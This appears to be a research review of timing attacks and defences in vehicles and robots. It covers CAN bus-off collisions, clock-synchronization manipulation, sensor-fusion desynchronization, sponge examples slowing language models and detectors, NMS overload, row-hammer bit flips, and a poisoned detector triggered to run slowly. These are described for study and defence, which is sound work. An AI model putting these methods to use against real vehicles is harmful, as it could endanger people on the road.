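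To cause a failure, the attacker sends a message with the victim's identifier at exactly the same moment as the victim. Neither unit backs off, and the victim detects an error at the first bit where it sends a 1 and the attacker sends a 0. *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that early versions of the attack needed about 20 rounds of collisions, while later ones need only one. Switching off automatic retransmission slows many versions, but messages corrupted by ordinary noise are then lost instead of delayed.

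Their survey found 107 papers on defending CAN, of which only five were mainly about keeping messages flowing. Forcing the attacking unit into bus-off can stop a flood if that unit obeys CAN's rules, but not if the attacker controls individual bits and can hold the wires at 0. Researchers have gained such control remotely on many ordinary units. Relays that disconnect a section of the wiring would stop this attacker too, but they are expensive and may cut off healthy units in the same section. A newer bus would not necessarily help. Serag and colleagues examined three and found that they share most of CAN's underlying weaknesses, because a unit that occupies a single shared channel keeps all the others off it.

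### Large messages over Wi-Fi

Many robots use ROS 2, an open-source framework whose middleware carries messages between programs. *Optimizing ROS 2 Communication for Wireless Robotic Systems* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure of large messages over Wi-Fi to three default settings.

The first is the block size. The middleware cuts a large message into blocks of up to 64 KB, and the network cuts each block into as many as 44 packets. Losing one packet makes the whole block useless. If 1% of packets are lost at random, a 44-packet block arrives intact with a probability of 0.99⁴⁴, or 64%. A 330 KB message needs about 220 packets, so the probability that the whole message arrives intact is 11%. Lee and colleagues measured a delivery rate of 9% when the middleware did not retransmit. Over wired Ethernet, every message arrived.

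With retransmission switched on, the sender checks for missing messages only every 3 seconds by default. A robot that receives 30 images a second may therefore receive a lost image 90 frames late. The sender resends the missing images together, so a stream of 65 KB messages that averages 16 Mbit/s can produce a burst of over 160 Mbit/s, which congests the link and causes further losses.

The third setting is the length of the queue. When the link breaks, the sending program keeps publishing, and the middleware stores up to 400 unacknowledged messages. It sends them in order when the link returns, so the receiver gets the oldest images first. After a 10-second break in a stream of 231 KB messages, the rate fell from 30 messages a second to as low as 5 and stayed low for a long time. With a queue of ten messages, the rate quickly returned to 30.

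Lee and colleagues made each block fit into one packet, checked for losses at twice the publishing rate and limited the queue to what the link could carry. The table shows the number of messages received per second and their average latency when 256 KB messages were sent between two laptops 30 times a second. They also tested alternatives, including a mode that uses TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic.

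| Link | Default settings | TCP mode | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 29.4 per second, 34 ms | 12.0 per second, 93 ms | 30.1 per second, 13 ms |
| 20% of packets lost | Failed | 0.05 per second | 30.0 per second, 44 ms |
| 20-second break | Failed | 13.0 per second, 69 ms | 24.2 per second, 34 ms |

The default settings failed at only 1% packet loss. However, tuning could not help once the stream needed more bandwidth than the link had. With 512 KB messages and 20% loss, the average latency was 1.3 seconds. The experiments also used artificial packet loss with one sender and one receiver, whereas real interference tends to come in bursts and robots often share a channel.

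*Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) reports that earlier mathematical models of ROS 2 communication commonly assumed a network without loss, so they would not have predicted these failures.

### Jamming and moving relays

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a robot uses, corrupting packets that the sender then has to resend. On Wi-Fi, the noise can also prevent transmission, because a sender waits while the channel is busy. Strong jamming has the same effect on the middleware as a broken link. In the experiment, the backlog kept the stream slow after the link had returned, so a few seconds of jamming could probably disrupt a robot with default settings for much longer.

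Links also break without an attacker. Zhu and colleagues point out that moving machines change the shape of a wireless network and that some switch off their radios to save energy. If a robot that relays messages for others drives behind a wall, messages are delayed or lost until the network finds another route.

Mobile networks have a similar problem when a vehicle moves from one base station to the next or loses its line of sight. A wired switch typically forwards a message within microseconds, with variations of a few hundred nanoseconds. Both figures are about a thousand times larger for 5G, according to measurements cited in *An (m,k)-firm Elevation Policy* (Egger, Laidig and colleagues, 2025).

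### Delaying one sensor

Many vehicles combine camera images with LiDAR scans, a step called *sensor fusion*. An attacker who controls a computer on the path from one sensor can hold back that sensor's packets without changing them, so cryptographic checks of the content still pass.

In *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* (2025), Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues simulated such attacks by pairing recorded images with scans from other moments. They measured *recall*, here the share of cars for which a detector produced a 3D box overlapping the true one by more than half. The table shows the results for urban traffic.

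| Detector | What it combines | No delay | Camera 200 ms late | LiDAR 200 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirConv-L | Raw data | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| EPNet | Features extracted from each sensor | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| CLOCs | Objects proposed from each sensor | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Frustum ConvNet | One sensor's data, filtered using the other's | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that combining raw data makes a detector more robust because the detector can use one sensor to compensate for the other. This is plausible, but they tested only one detector of each type, and VirConv-L is also the newest of the four.

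Recall can be low even when the detector finds the car. If the box for a 4 m car is 1.33 m too far forward or back, its intersection over union with the true box is 0.5 and it no longer counts. At a relative speed of 20 m/s, a delay of 67 ms is enough to cause this error. In some scenes recall rose again, misleadingly, at longer delays because the late box was matched to a different car that had reached the same place.

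### When the clock is wrong

A wrong clock has the same effect as a late sensor, even if every message arrives promptly. Fusion software uses timestamps to match camera images with LiDAR scans. Suppose the LiDAR's clock is 50 ms ahead, so a scan taken at 100 ms is stamped 150 ms. The software pairs it with a camera image taken at 150 ms. An object approaching at 20 m/s moves 20 × 0.05 = 1 m between the two measurements, so the sensors place it 1 m apart. The error is also 1 m for a parked car if the vehicle itself is travelling at 20 m/s, and 2 m if the vehicle and an oncoming car are each travelling at that speed.

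Clocks can drift apart by accident, so vehicle computers regularly synchronize them over the network. In the Precision Time Protocol, a master clock sends a message at time t₁, which arrives at t₂ by the local clock. The local computer replies at t₃, and the reply reaches the master at t₄. The local clock's error is then

[(t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)] / 2

provided that both directions take equally long. An attacker who delays only the master's messages by 100 ms adds 100 ms to the first bracket. The local computer "corrects" its clock by 50 ms too much, which is the error in the example. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites work by Barreto and colleagues in which a box inserted into the cable shifted a clock in this way. The protocol cannot detect the shift, because it has no other measurement of the delay. Clocks that take their time from GPS are vulnerable to false satellite signals instead.

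Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, attacked the clocks on a test network of four small computers. Two computers replayed recorded camera and LiDAR data about ten times a second, a third combined the data, and the fourth was malicious. The malicious computer advertised a better clock than the others, so the clock-synchronization protocol's normal election made it the master.

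The malicious master then set the time back by 200 ms every 220 ms. ROS 2 does not publish a message with an earlier timestamp than the previous one, so the sensors stopped publishing until their clocks caught up. When they resumed, new data had timestamps close to those of older data. The fusion software accepted pairs whose timestamps differed by up to 100 ms, so it wrongly paired data whose true times often differed by more.

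The researchers measured the effect on perception separately, using recorded drives. Delaying the LiDAR by one frame cut the MVXNet detector's average precision for cars from 84.1 to 9.7, while delaying the camera had little effect. The camera mattered more for a system that tracks cars from frame to frame, where delaying it by three frames reduced tracking accuracy by 73%. When both sensors were five frames late, accuracy fell by only 1.4% because their data still matched each other, but a car relying on those tracks would be steering by outdated information.

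In a simulation with Autoware, Shahriar and colleagues had an attacker impersonate the LiDAR sensors and send old scans with new timestamps just before the genuine ones were due. In one run, the car failed to see an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They did not test a real vehicle, and the attacks require access to the car's internal network.

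### Keeping delay within bounds

*Time-sensitive networking* (TSN), a set of Ethernet standards, reserves transmission times for urgent messages. Each switch opens and closes its queues according to a shared schedule, so a camera stream can't delay a brake command. The switches can also discard messages that arrive outside their expected window, which limits flooding but may also drop a message that is only slightly late. The schedule works only if the switches have synchronized clocks, and Shahriar and colleagues note that TSN's synchronization protocol has no built-in cryptographic authentication.

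Egger and colleagues propose a fallback for networks that combine TSN with 5G. When a message arrives late, a preset pattern determines whether the switch discards it or forwards it with the highest priority. All the switches need the same pattern, because if each kept its own count, one might drop the first message and the next switch the second, and the receiver would get neither.

In a simulation with 20 ms deadlines and 5G delays of up to 19.2 ms, the method ensured that at least one message in any three arrived on time, which is a (2,3) constraint. It added less than 0.19 ms when the network was operating normally. In a physical test, a control system stayed stable with one message in two arriving on time. No scheduling method can make a message arrive on time if the 5G delay alone exceeds the deadline.

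Sending copies of each message over separate paths protects against a single broken link. With 5G, this requires separate radio equipment for each path, and a jammer may still block both paths if they use the same frequencies.

Zhu and colleagues use *Glossy floods* to deliver messages over low-power wireless networks. One machine transmits, and every machine that receives the message repeats it at the same moment, so the message spreads outwards. There are no fixed routes to repair when a relay moves. *Feedback Control Goes Wireless* (2018) explains that control software can therefore ignore the state of individual links. The flood also synchronizes the machines' clocks to within a microsecond, according to *The Time-Triggered Wireless Architecture* (2020).

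*Application-Aware Scheduling of Networked Applications over the Low-Power Wireless Bus*, by Wardega and Li, presents a scheduler for these floods that decides when each task runs and how its messages spread. Repeating a message more times makes it more likely to arrive, but takes longer and uses more energy. An engineer can start from the (m,K) constraint that a controller tolerates and choose flood settings to meet it. Whether the constraint holds depends on the losses assumed for each setting, so a jammer that transmits for longer than m messages will break it. Low-power radios are also too slow for camera images.

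### Checking age and time

A receiver can reject data older than a set limit. For example, to keep displacement within 1 m at 20 m/s, it would reject anything older than 50 ms. This turns a late message into a missing one, which is useful if the controller can tolerate a few missing updates. The limit is harder to choose for sensor fusion because sensors measure at different rates. *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion* (Kuhse, Günzel et al., 2026) lets designers specify which measurements belong together, which gave more accurate estimates of misalignment for a camera and LiDAR.

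An age check is reliable only if the clock it uses is accurate. *PTPsec* (2024) describes how to detect delay attacks on clock synchronization by comparing measurements over several separate network paths. The method works if at least one path has the same delay in both directions, but the additional paths need extra cabling.

Shahriar and colleagues instead trained a detector to flag when camera and LiDAR data stop matching. It scored 0.97 to 0.99 for constant delays and 0.88 to 0.92 for random ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. These scores may not be good enough for continuous use, because at ten frames a second, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

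### What authentication costs

Authentication would stop an impostor from acting as the master clock or sending old scans under a sensor's name. The usual objection is that it adds delay, which is a serious problem on CAN. A CAN message holds only 64 bits of data, and the automotive software standard AUTOSAR suggests using 24 of them for authentication, so any message with more than 40 bits of data needs a second transmission.

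If this doubled every message in the braking example, the command would arrive within 6.2 ms instead of 3.2 ms. That is still acceptable for a 10 ms period, but those 11 messages would occupy 59% of the bus instead of 30%. A bus already more than half full could not carry the extra traffic.

The control units also need time to compute and check the codes. Serag and colleagues rate this overhead as low, moderate or high but give no times, so we can't tell from their survey whether authentication would fit a particular deadline. The 6.25 µs measured for *CAN Disabler* covers a whitelist check, which involves no cryptography. To spare the control units, a central monitor can check the codes and destroy forged messages during transmission.

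On Ethernet, a 16-byte code adds about 1% to a full packet and takes 1.3 µs to send at 100 Mbit/s, which is negligible next to the 50 ms clock error in the example. Computing the code may still be difficult for a small sensor. Some schemes for CAN send the code in a later message to avoid lengthening the first, but a receiver that waits for the code before acting then uses older data. If the code arrives 10 ms later, a car at 20 m/s travels another 20 cm.

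## The 2020 proposal to manage lateness across layers

Authentication, error checks and recovery all take time from the same schedule, so a car with time for any one of them may not have time for all three. In *Know the Unknowns*, Zhu and colleagues proposed treating the available time as an allowed number of missed deadlines. For example, a steering controller might tolerate two misses in any ten jobs. In their framework, a job counts as one of those misses if it runs late, if a transient fault spoils its result, or if the computer skips it on purpose to save time.

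Earlier research had mostly dealt with one half of the problem at a time. Scheduling researchers calculated how often a task could miss its deadline, while control researchers calculated whether a machine stayed stable under a given pattern of misses. Vreman and colleagues noted that the guarantees engineers could obtain for a real-time computer did not always match the constraints that control analysis could handle.

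Zhu and colleagues divided the work among three layers. At the function layer, engineers find the (m,K) constraints under which the machine stays safe and stable, for example with the SAW tool described earlier. At the software layer, they decide how to use the permitted misses. At the operating-system layer, the scheduler must keep the misses within those constraints.

Counting late, faulty and skipped jobs as the same event works only if the system detects the faults, because an undetected fault sends a wrong command to the actuators. The actuators must also respond the same way in all three cases, either by holding the last command or by applying zero.

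### What misses cost a controller

Missed deadlines can slow a controller's recovery from a disturbance long before they make the controller unstable. In *Security-driven Codesign with Weakly-hard Constraints for Real-time Embedded Systems*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore count the control periods until the disturbance's effect falls below a chosen threshold.

In the earlier single-number example, each met deadline multiplies the error by 0.5 and each miss multiplies it by 1.2. Without misses, the error falls below 10% of its original size in four periods. If every other job misses its deadline and the disturbance arrives just before a miss, the same drop takes ten periods. The system is stable in both cases, but with a 100 ms period, recovery takes 1 second instead of 0.4 seconds.

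### Spending misses on security checks

Liang and colleagues used the permitted misses to make room for intrusion detection. Their industrial example, derived from an experimental vehicle, had 41 tasks on nine control units and 83 CAN messages. They added tasks that check selected messages for anomalies. If an attack begins just after one check has started, the monitoring task detects it only at the end of the next check. A monitoring task that runs every 20 ms and finishes within 5 ms may take 25 ms to detect an attack; if it runs every 80 ms, detection may take 85 ms. More frequent checks detect attacks sooner but make more control jobs late.

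Only control tasks could miss deadlines. When one did, the operating system killed the job and the actuators applied zero. The researchers searched for a good design with simulated annealing, which makes random changes and mostly keeps those that improve the result. Each change moved a monitoring task to another control unit, swapped its priority with that of another task, or altered its period. The program then simulated the schedule until it repeated, recorded which control jobs missed their deadlines, and checked whether every controller remained stable and recovered quickly enough under that pattern of misses.

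The table gives their score for detection delay, in which each message's worst delay is divided by its ideal delay. Lower is better.

| Messages to monitor | Some misses permitted | No misses permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.42 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 1.85 | 2.38 |
| 40 | 2.22 | 2.93 |
| 50 | 2.66 | No workable design found |
| 60 | 2.85 | No workable design found |

Permitting misses improved the score by 24% at 40 messages. The results for 50 and 60 messages matter more, because the search could not fit the monitoring in at all under hard deadlines. However, running every monitor at its ideal rate for 50 messages made the control tasks miss so many deadlines that the stability test failed.

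That test covers only the repeating pattern from the simulation, in which every job takes its worst-case execution time. If some jobs finish early or start late, the misses may fall in a different order, which can make the system unstable, as in the three-variable example of Gaukler and colleagues.

### Spending misses on error detection

In *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2020) used tolerable deadline misses to make time for detecting transient faults. A task can either use built-in checks, such as verifying that its instructions run in a valid order, or run twice and compare the results. They assumed that built-in checks catch 70% of errors and that comparison catches all of them. When the system detects an error, it immediately reruns the task.

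The proposal's example has four tasks on one core, each needing 1 time unit, with periods of 3, 5, 6 and 10 units. The task with the longest period is a controller with a deadline of 10 units. If tasks with shorter periods go first, the controller responds within 5 units. If it runs twice to compare results, it responds within 9. After an error, it has to run a third time and finishes at 12, missing its deadline. A designer who forbids misses therefore can't use this check, but one whose controller tolerates a (2,10) constraint can if errors are rare.

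The researchers measured *error coverage*, the probability that the system either detects an error or is idle when the error occurs. They compared designs with and without permitted misses on 50 artificial sets of tasks. Both designs reached full coverage when the tasks used less than 40% of the processor. Permitting misses helped at higher loads, with a maximum coverage of about 0.7 at 70% load and 0.5 at 80%. At 90%, neither design achieved useful coverage.

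They also tested nine tasks from a prototype driver-assistance system, along with four controllers they added. The original tasks were too slow to meet their deadlines, so they scaled down the execution times. With the times halved, the highest coverage was 0.46 on four cores and 0.76 on five. On four cores, errors that fell in idle time accounted for about 0.27 of the coverage. The study gives no result for this system under hard deadlines, so it does not show how much the permitted misses contributed.

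### Scheduling by recent hits and misses

The operating system still has to make sure no task exceeds its budget. Fixed priorities do this poorly, because the scheduler keeps favouring the same task even when that task could tolerate a missed deadline.

*Job-Class-Level Fixed Priority Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems* (Choi, Kim and Zhu, 2019) gives an example with two tasks. The first needs 6 time units in every 11 and may miss two deadlines in four. The second needs 4 units in every 7 and may miss four deadlines in seven. Running every job would take 112% of the processor's time, while running only the required jobs would take 52%. Yet one of the tasks misses too many deadlines, whichever has the higher fixed priority.

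The proposed scheduler sorts each task's jobs into classes by how many consecutive deadlines the task has just met. A task's priority falls each time it meets a deadline and returns to the highest level after a set number of consecutive misses, which is one for both tasks here.

Both tasks are ready at time 0 in their top class, and the second task runs first. It finishes at 4, and the first task runs from 4 to 10. The second task's next job becomes ready at 7 but has dropped a class, so it waits until 10 and finishes at 14, exactly at its deadline. The first task then runs again from 14 to 20, also on time. At 20, the second task's third job has only one time unit left before its deadline at 21, so it misses the deadline. This miss returns the task to its top class, and its fourth job finishes on time at 25.

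Choi and colleagues check a set of tasks by calculating the longest response time for each class. If a task is allowed to miss at least half of its deadlines, they only need to show that jobs in its top class are always on time. Otherwise, they list the possible sequences of met and missed deadlines and compare them with the constraint. For 50 tasks, the analysis took an average of 0.03 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 3, while an earlier method took 79 seconds on a faster Intel processor. A robot could therefore run the new test before accepting another task.

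Zhu and colleagues describe the gain as up to 56% higher schedulability, meaning that more sets of tasks satisfy their constraints. In the 2019 experiment, 56% was the share of task sets that the new method could guarantee when the tasks would use 95% of the processor. This was roughly double the 26% guaranteed by the better of two earlier methods; the other guaranteed 16%. Part of the advantage came from aborting late jobs, since the better earlier method lets them finish.

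The benefit fell sharply for tasks that are allowed to miss fewer than half of their deadlines. Many controllers are probably in this group. For the industrial process that Vreman and colleagues tested, they could prove stability with at most one missed deadline in three when the system aborted late jobs.

### Four ways to treat a late job

Choi and Kim, in *A Unified Runtime Framework for Weakly-hard Real-time Systems* (2019), implemented four policies in Linux. The system can abort a late job (called kill earlier), let it finish late, skip a job in advance, or let a late job finish and skip the next one (called skip-next earlier). Skipping in advance can follow a fixed pattern or depend on whether enough time remains.

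The researchers tried the policies on a Raspberry Pi with tasks that needed more processor time than was available. The table shows how often one task broke its (m,K) constraint while the system released 31,578 of its jobs. The last column covers all tasks.

| Policy | Violations of the constraint | Processor time spent on punctual jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Abort at the deadline | 15,035 | 80% |
| Complete late | 31,577 | 75% |
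| Skip in advance if too little time remains | 31,577 | 75% |
| Skip in advance by a fixed pattern | 0 | 51% |
| Complete late and skip the next job | 25,563 | 77% |

Only the fixed-pattern policy satisfied the constraint, but it did the least useful work because it skipped jobs of more urgent tasks even when the processor had time for them. One set of tasks can't establish a general ranking of the policies, and this set came from earlier work on schedules with fixed skips. The results do show that an overloaded system can keep its processor busy with jobs that finish on time and still violate a constraint almost continuously.

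Aborting a job requires care because the job may be halfway through changing data that the next job will use. Choi and Kim save a task's position at the start of each job and return to it after an abort. Saving and returning each took less than 10 µs. However, a task that holds a lock or has changed shared data needs extra code to release the lock or undo the change.

An engineer who combines parts of the framework has to use one policy for deadline misses throughout. SAW, the security study and job-class scheduling all abort late jobs, and SAW and the security study also apply a zero command after a miss. The fault-detection study lets late jobs finish and holds the last command, so a constraint proved safe in SAW is not necessarily safe for a controller in that study.

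### When a controller can safely skip a step

Skipping saves computation and energy when a controller has little to correct, but a fixed pattern of skips doesn't adapt to what the machine is doing. In *Opportunistic Intermittent Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020) instead decide when to skip based on the machine's current state.

The method uses three nested sets of states. The largest contains every state that is safe now. The middle one is an *invariant set*, which the machine never leaves as long as the controller runs at every step, even under the worst disturbance the designer allowed for. The smallest contains the states from which the machine would still be in the invariant set after one step with zero command. A monitor checks the state at every step and lets the controller skip a run only when the state is in the smallest set.

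In the single-number example, the safe limit is now 1.5 and a disturbance can add up to 0.1 per step. If the controller runs when the error is 1.5, the error falls to at most 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.85, so every safe state is in the invariant set. A skip is safe only if 1.2x + 0.1 is at most 1.5, where x is the current error, so x can be at most about 1.17. From 1.0, the controller may skip a step, but the error may then be as high as 1.3, at which point the controller has to run.

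This guarantee holds for any rule that chooses among the permitted skips, so the rule needs no separate proof. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to choose when to skip. In simulations of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, they report significant reductions in energy use and computation. The calculation applies to linear systems with bounded disturbances, and the monitor needs an accurate measurement of the state. Zhu and colleagues describe an extension that switches among several neural controllers instead of skipping.

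### Attackers can exceed the budget

In the abstract of a 2021 talk, Zhu listed malicious attacks, timing violations and soft errors among the disturbances that the framework could mitigate. But an (m,K) constraint limits deadline misses only if something prevents misses beyond the limit. Random faults are usually too rare to exceed it, but an attacker can deliberately try to.

Suppose a perception task runs ten times a second under a (2,10) constraint and misses 1% of its deadlines at random. A third miss within ten jobs would occur about once every 50 minutes, so ordinary lateness can break the constraint if it is frequent enough. Interference that comes in bursts would break it sooner. An attacker who can delay three jobs in a row could break it in 0.3 seconds, and could wait to do so until the car is overtaking or braking hard.

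SAW's guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the worst moment, provided the attacker causes no more than m misses in K jobs, because its analysis covers all permitted patterns from every state in its starting set. The security study's stability test is weaker, because an attacker could stay within the same number of misses but change their order.

The fault-detection study is more exposed to attack because it assumes at most one error before the schedule repeats. Suppose an attacker flips bits repeatedly and causes one error in every controller job in the four-task illustration. Every error is still detected, but each job has to run three times to recover. If all the tasks start together, the first three controller jobs finish at 12, 23 and 30 units, while their deadlines are at 10, 20 and 30. This pattern repeats, so two out of three jobs are late and the (2,10) constraint fails.

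Safe skipping has a similar weakness. In the example with a limit of 1.5, the monitor forbids a skip when the error is 1.3, but an attack could still make the controller miss that step, and the error could then reach 1.66. A designer could leave a margin by permitting skips only when the error is below about 0.89. The error would then be at most 1.17 after a skip, and at most 1.5 if an attack forced a miss on the next step. A second consecutive forced miss could still push it past the limit.

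### Enforcing the bound at run time

To meet this objection, the operating system has to enforce the constraint while the machine runs. Under (2,10), it can track the last nine jobs. If two of them missed their deadlines, the next job must be on time, so the system can give it a higher priority or postpone less important work. Job-class scheduling does something similar by returning a task to its top class after a limited number of misses.

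This works against a malicious program that tries to take too much processor time. The scheduler can limit how often and how long the program runs, so the other tasks still get the time guaranteed by the analysis.

Priority does not help if the critical job itself becomes slower. Programs on other cores can slow it through the shared cache, as Bechtel and Yun showed on the Raspberry Pi 3, the model that Choi and colleagues used for their scheduler. An image that makes a detector do more work has the same effect. A scheduler also cannot recover data that a jammer has kept from arriving.

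In these cases, the system can count the misses but can't prevent the next one, so it has to switch to a simpler controller before it exceeds the permitted number of misses. If the deadline is 100 ms after release and the simpler controller needs 5 ms, that controller must start by 95 ms and have the processor to itself from then on. It also needs recent enough sensor data.

Some attackers first study the schedule to learn when a critical task runs. *Enhancing Attack Resilience in Real-Time Systems through Variable Control Task Sampling Rates* (2024) considers an attacker who has taken over a less critical program and uses the shared schedule to target a trusted controller. Its defence gives each controller several possible sampling periods, all of which fit the schedule. *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) instead delays individual jobs of the targeted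 task. The delays are short enough that this task and all less urgent ones still meet their deadlines, but the control commands come later, which somewhat reduces performance.

*REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026) combines an explicit attacker with an (m,K) budget. When a detector flags a task, the system calculates how much extra delay the task can tolerate. It can then clear the task's data from the cache, restart the task, or do both. Clearing the cache takes a fraction of the task's normal execution time, while a restart takes a full execution. A restart may make the job late, so the system checks the record of recent deadline misses before restarting the task.

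Banerjee and Hasan report a "feasibility overhead" of 0.06% with 80% of the processor in use, compared with 29% under hard deadlines. The method assumes that the detector works correctly, and it can't handle an attacker who tampers with a resource only before the task uses it. If incidents become too frequent to absorb, the system raises an alarm and stops adding recovery work, so that an attacker can't use the recoveries to overload it. After that, Banerjee and Hasan consider the system's state unreliable.

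### Work since 2020

Zhu and colleagues named multicore processors and interference in shared memory as gaps in their framework. In *Toward Practical Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems* (2021), Choi, Kim and Zhu developed job-class scheduling further and listed the lack of multicore support as a limit of existing methods. *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (2024) extends the approach to a scheduler that manages several cores together. Such a scheduler makes better use of the cores, but its guarantees still depend on a reliable execution time for each job, and memory traffic from other cores can change that time.

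Wang, Liang and colleagues, in *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems*, use the permitted deadline misses to improve the performance of the car's functions rather than to add security or fault checks. Xu and colleagues, who include a coauthor of the 2019 security study, consider a processor that is too busy to meet every deadline and schedule the unavoidable misses so that each machine stays within a set distance of its ideal path. They also use a statistical method that is less cautious than a proof covering every case.

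Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to learned perception. When several neural networks estimate different parts of a machine's state, the ones whose estimates affect safety most get more computing power. For example, an error in a car's distance from the lane edge may matter more than an equally large error in its position along the road. This extends the budget from missed deadlines to inaccurate results. The 2020 framework counted inaccurate results only when a detected fault turned them into missed deadlines.

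## Inputs and bit flips that slow perception, 2021 onwards

An attacker can make a car miss more deadlines than it can tolerate by giving its perception software an input that takes unusually long to process.

Until about 2021, research on attacks against neural networks dealt mostly with *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. In *Sponge Examples* (2021), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues searched instead for inputs, called *sponge examples*, that made a network use as much time and energy as possible. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of the research that followed, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that sponge examples often raised the time and energy used by language models about 30-fold. In one demonstration, a cloud translation service took 6 seconds to respond instead of 1 ms.

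Most of that slowdown came from making the model process and generate more tokens. A smaller part came from sponge examples producing fewer zeros inside the network, which left less work to save for hardware that skips multiplications by zero. An ordinary image classifier generates no text and performs the same operations on every image of a given size, so only the second effect remains, and it is weak. Te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek later found an energy increase of at most about 3% on the image classifiers they tested, and could not reproduce the original results.

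A car's perception software is easier to slow down than a classifier because it has further steps whose running time depends on what the network finds. In their survey, Gu and colleagues call the common mechanism *intermediate-work amplification*, in which an input of ordinary size makes a stage inside the system handle far more items than usual, such as candidate boxes, tracked objects or, in the large models that control some robots, generated tokens. Unlike a flood on a CAN bus, the attack needs no extra messages, so a limit on message rate does not stop it.

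The *amplification factor* is the resource use or latency of a computation under attack divided by its normal value. It can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated from items or from time.

### Overloading non-maximum suppression

For an image of 640 × 640 pixels, the detector YOLOv5 proposes up to 25,200 boxes, each with a confidence score. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) discards the boxes with low scores and sorts the rest. It keeps the highest-scoring box, removes any others that overlap it too much, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. In an ordinary image, few boxes pass the score filter. An attacker changes the pixels so that thousands of boxes that contain no object get high scores.

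Comparing every pair among n candidates takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 378 for 28 candidates and 288 million for 24,000. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, approximate the running time of NMS for large numbers of candidates as

time = s × (C² + B × C)

where C is the number of candidates that enter, B is the number of boxes that leave, and s depends on the hardware. If NMS removes nothing, B equals C and the time is only about twice what it would be if NMS removed almost everything. The number entering therefore matters much more than the number leaving. To check this, the researchers changed the overlap setting on a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and similar devices. The median time was 200 ms when about 550 boxes remained and 245 ms when all of roughly 24,000 did. With few candidates, fixed overheads dominate instead, which is probably why YOLOv3 took about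 the same time on crowded and empty streets in the tests described earlier.

*Phantom Sponges* (2023), by Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, was an early attack on the speed of NMS. The attacker prepares one fixed pattern in advance, called a *universal perturbation*, and adds it to every image. The pattern creates false boxes but is meant to leave the real detections in place, so that a loss of accuracy does not reveal the attack. *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception* (2025), by Muller, Song and colleagues, reports that the attack increased detection time by 45%.

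Overload, the attack by Chen and colleagues, computes a new pattern for each image and directs it towards areas with few boxes. The researchers altered 1,000 photographs and processed them on the Jetson NX. With the detector YOLOv5s, the median time for the network and NMS together rose from 16.4 to 217.8 ms, a factor of about 13. The number of candidates grew far more, by a factor of about 860. The image with the median time had 28 candidates among the original photographs and 24,000 among the altered ones. With the smaller YOLOv5n, the median time rose from 11.5 to 128.9 ms, a factor of about 11.

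The effect also depended on the computer. In a test with a continuous stream of images, the average time per image on the Jetson rose from 23 to 230 ms. On three more powerful graphics processors, it rose by a factor of 3.4 to 5.6, to 52–62 ms. A perception task with a 100 ms deadline would miss it on the Jetson but could still meet it on the other three. When only a quarter of the images were altered, the Jetson's average was 81 ms.

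Overload is easy to notice if anyone checks the detections, because it cut the detector's standard accuracy score almost to zero. An attack seems to get harder to hide as it slows the detector more. Xia, Gao and Shi, in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* (2026), tried to slow a detector while preserving its original detections. According to the survey, their most aggressive setting raised the total time from 15.2 to 41.4 ms, but the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before. A stealthier setting preserved 64% of the original detections and took 24.0 ms.

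All these attacks are *white-box*, meaning the attacker knows the network's structure and weights. The attacker may need to know the exact network, since Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) found that neither Phantom Sponges nor Overload transferred to other YOLO versions or model sizes.

### Slowing a detector with bit flips

An attacker can also overload NMS by changing the detector's weights in memory instead of the image. A trained detector gives background areas a score close to zero. It applies the same weights at every position in the image, so changing a few of them can raise the background scores everywhere.

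In *Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection*, Sistla, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights that most influence these scores. In preliminary experiments, changing fewer than ten weights produced up to 8,000 false objects. In the full attack, up to 38,000 candidates reached NMS, and 31 flipped bits raised latency by a factor of up to 20.4, to 71.6 ms, which implies a normal latency of about 3.5 ms. The increased latency would take up most of a 100 ms perception period but would not exceed it by itself.

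The proposed attack flips the bits with row hammer, the rapid, repeated memory access described earlier. The attacker needs some test images, full knowledge of the model and a malicious program running on the victim's computer. This is more access than altering an image requires, but the damage lasts until the system reloads the weights.

Error-correcting memory would probably repair many of the 31 flips, but Sistla and colleagues cite evidence that it is also vulnerable to row hammer.

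Attackers can create a similar weakness during training. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) poisoned a detector's training data so that NMS took longer on images containing a chosen trigger, while accuracy on other images stayed the same.

### False tracks that persist

After detection, a tracker links the boxes in successive frames so that the planner can tell how each object is moving. It predicts where each tracked object should be and compares these predictions with the new detections. It updates the tracks that match and starts a new track for each unmatched detection. It also keeps unmatched tracks for a while, in case the object is only hidden temporarily, like a pedestrian behind a parked van.

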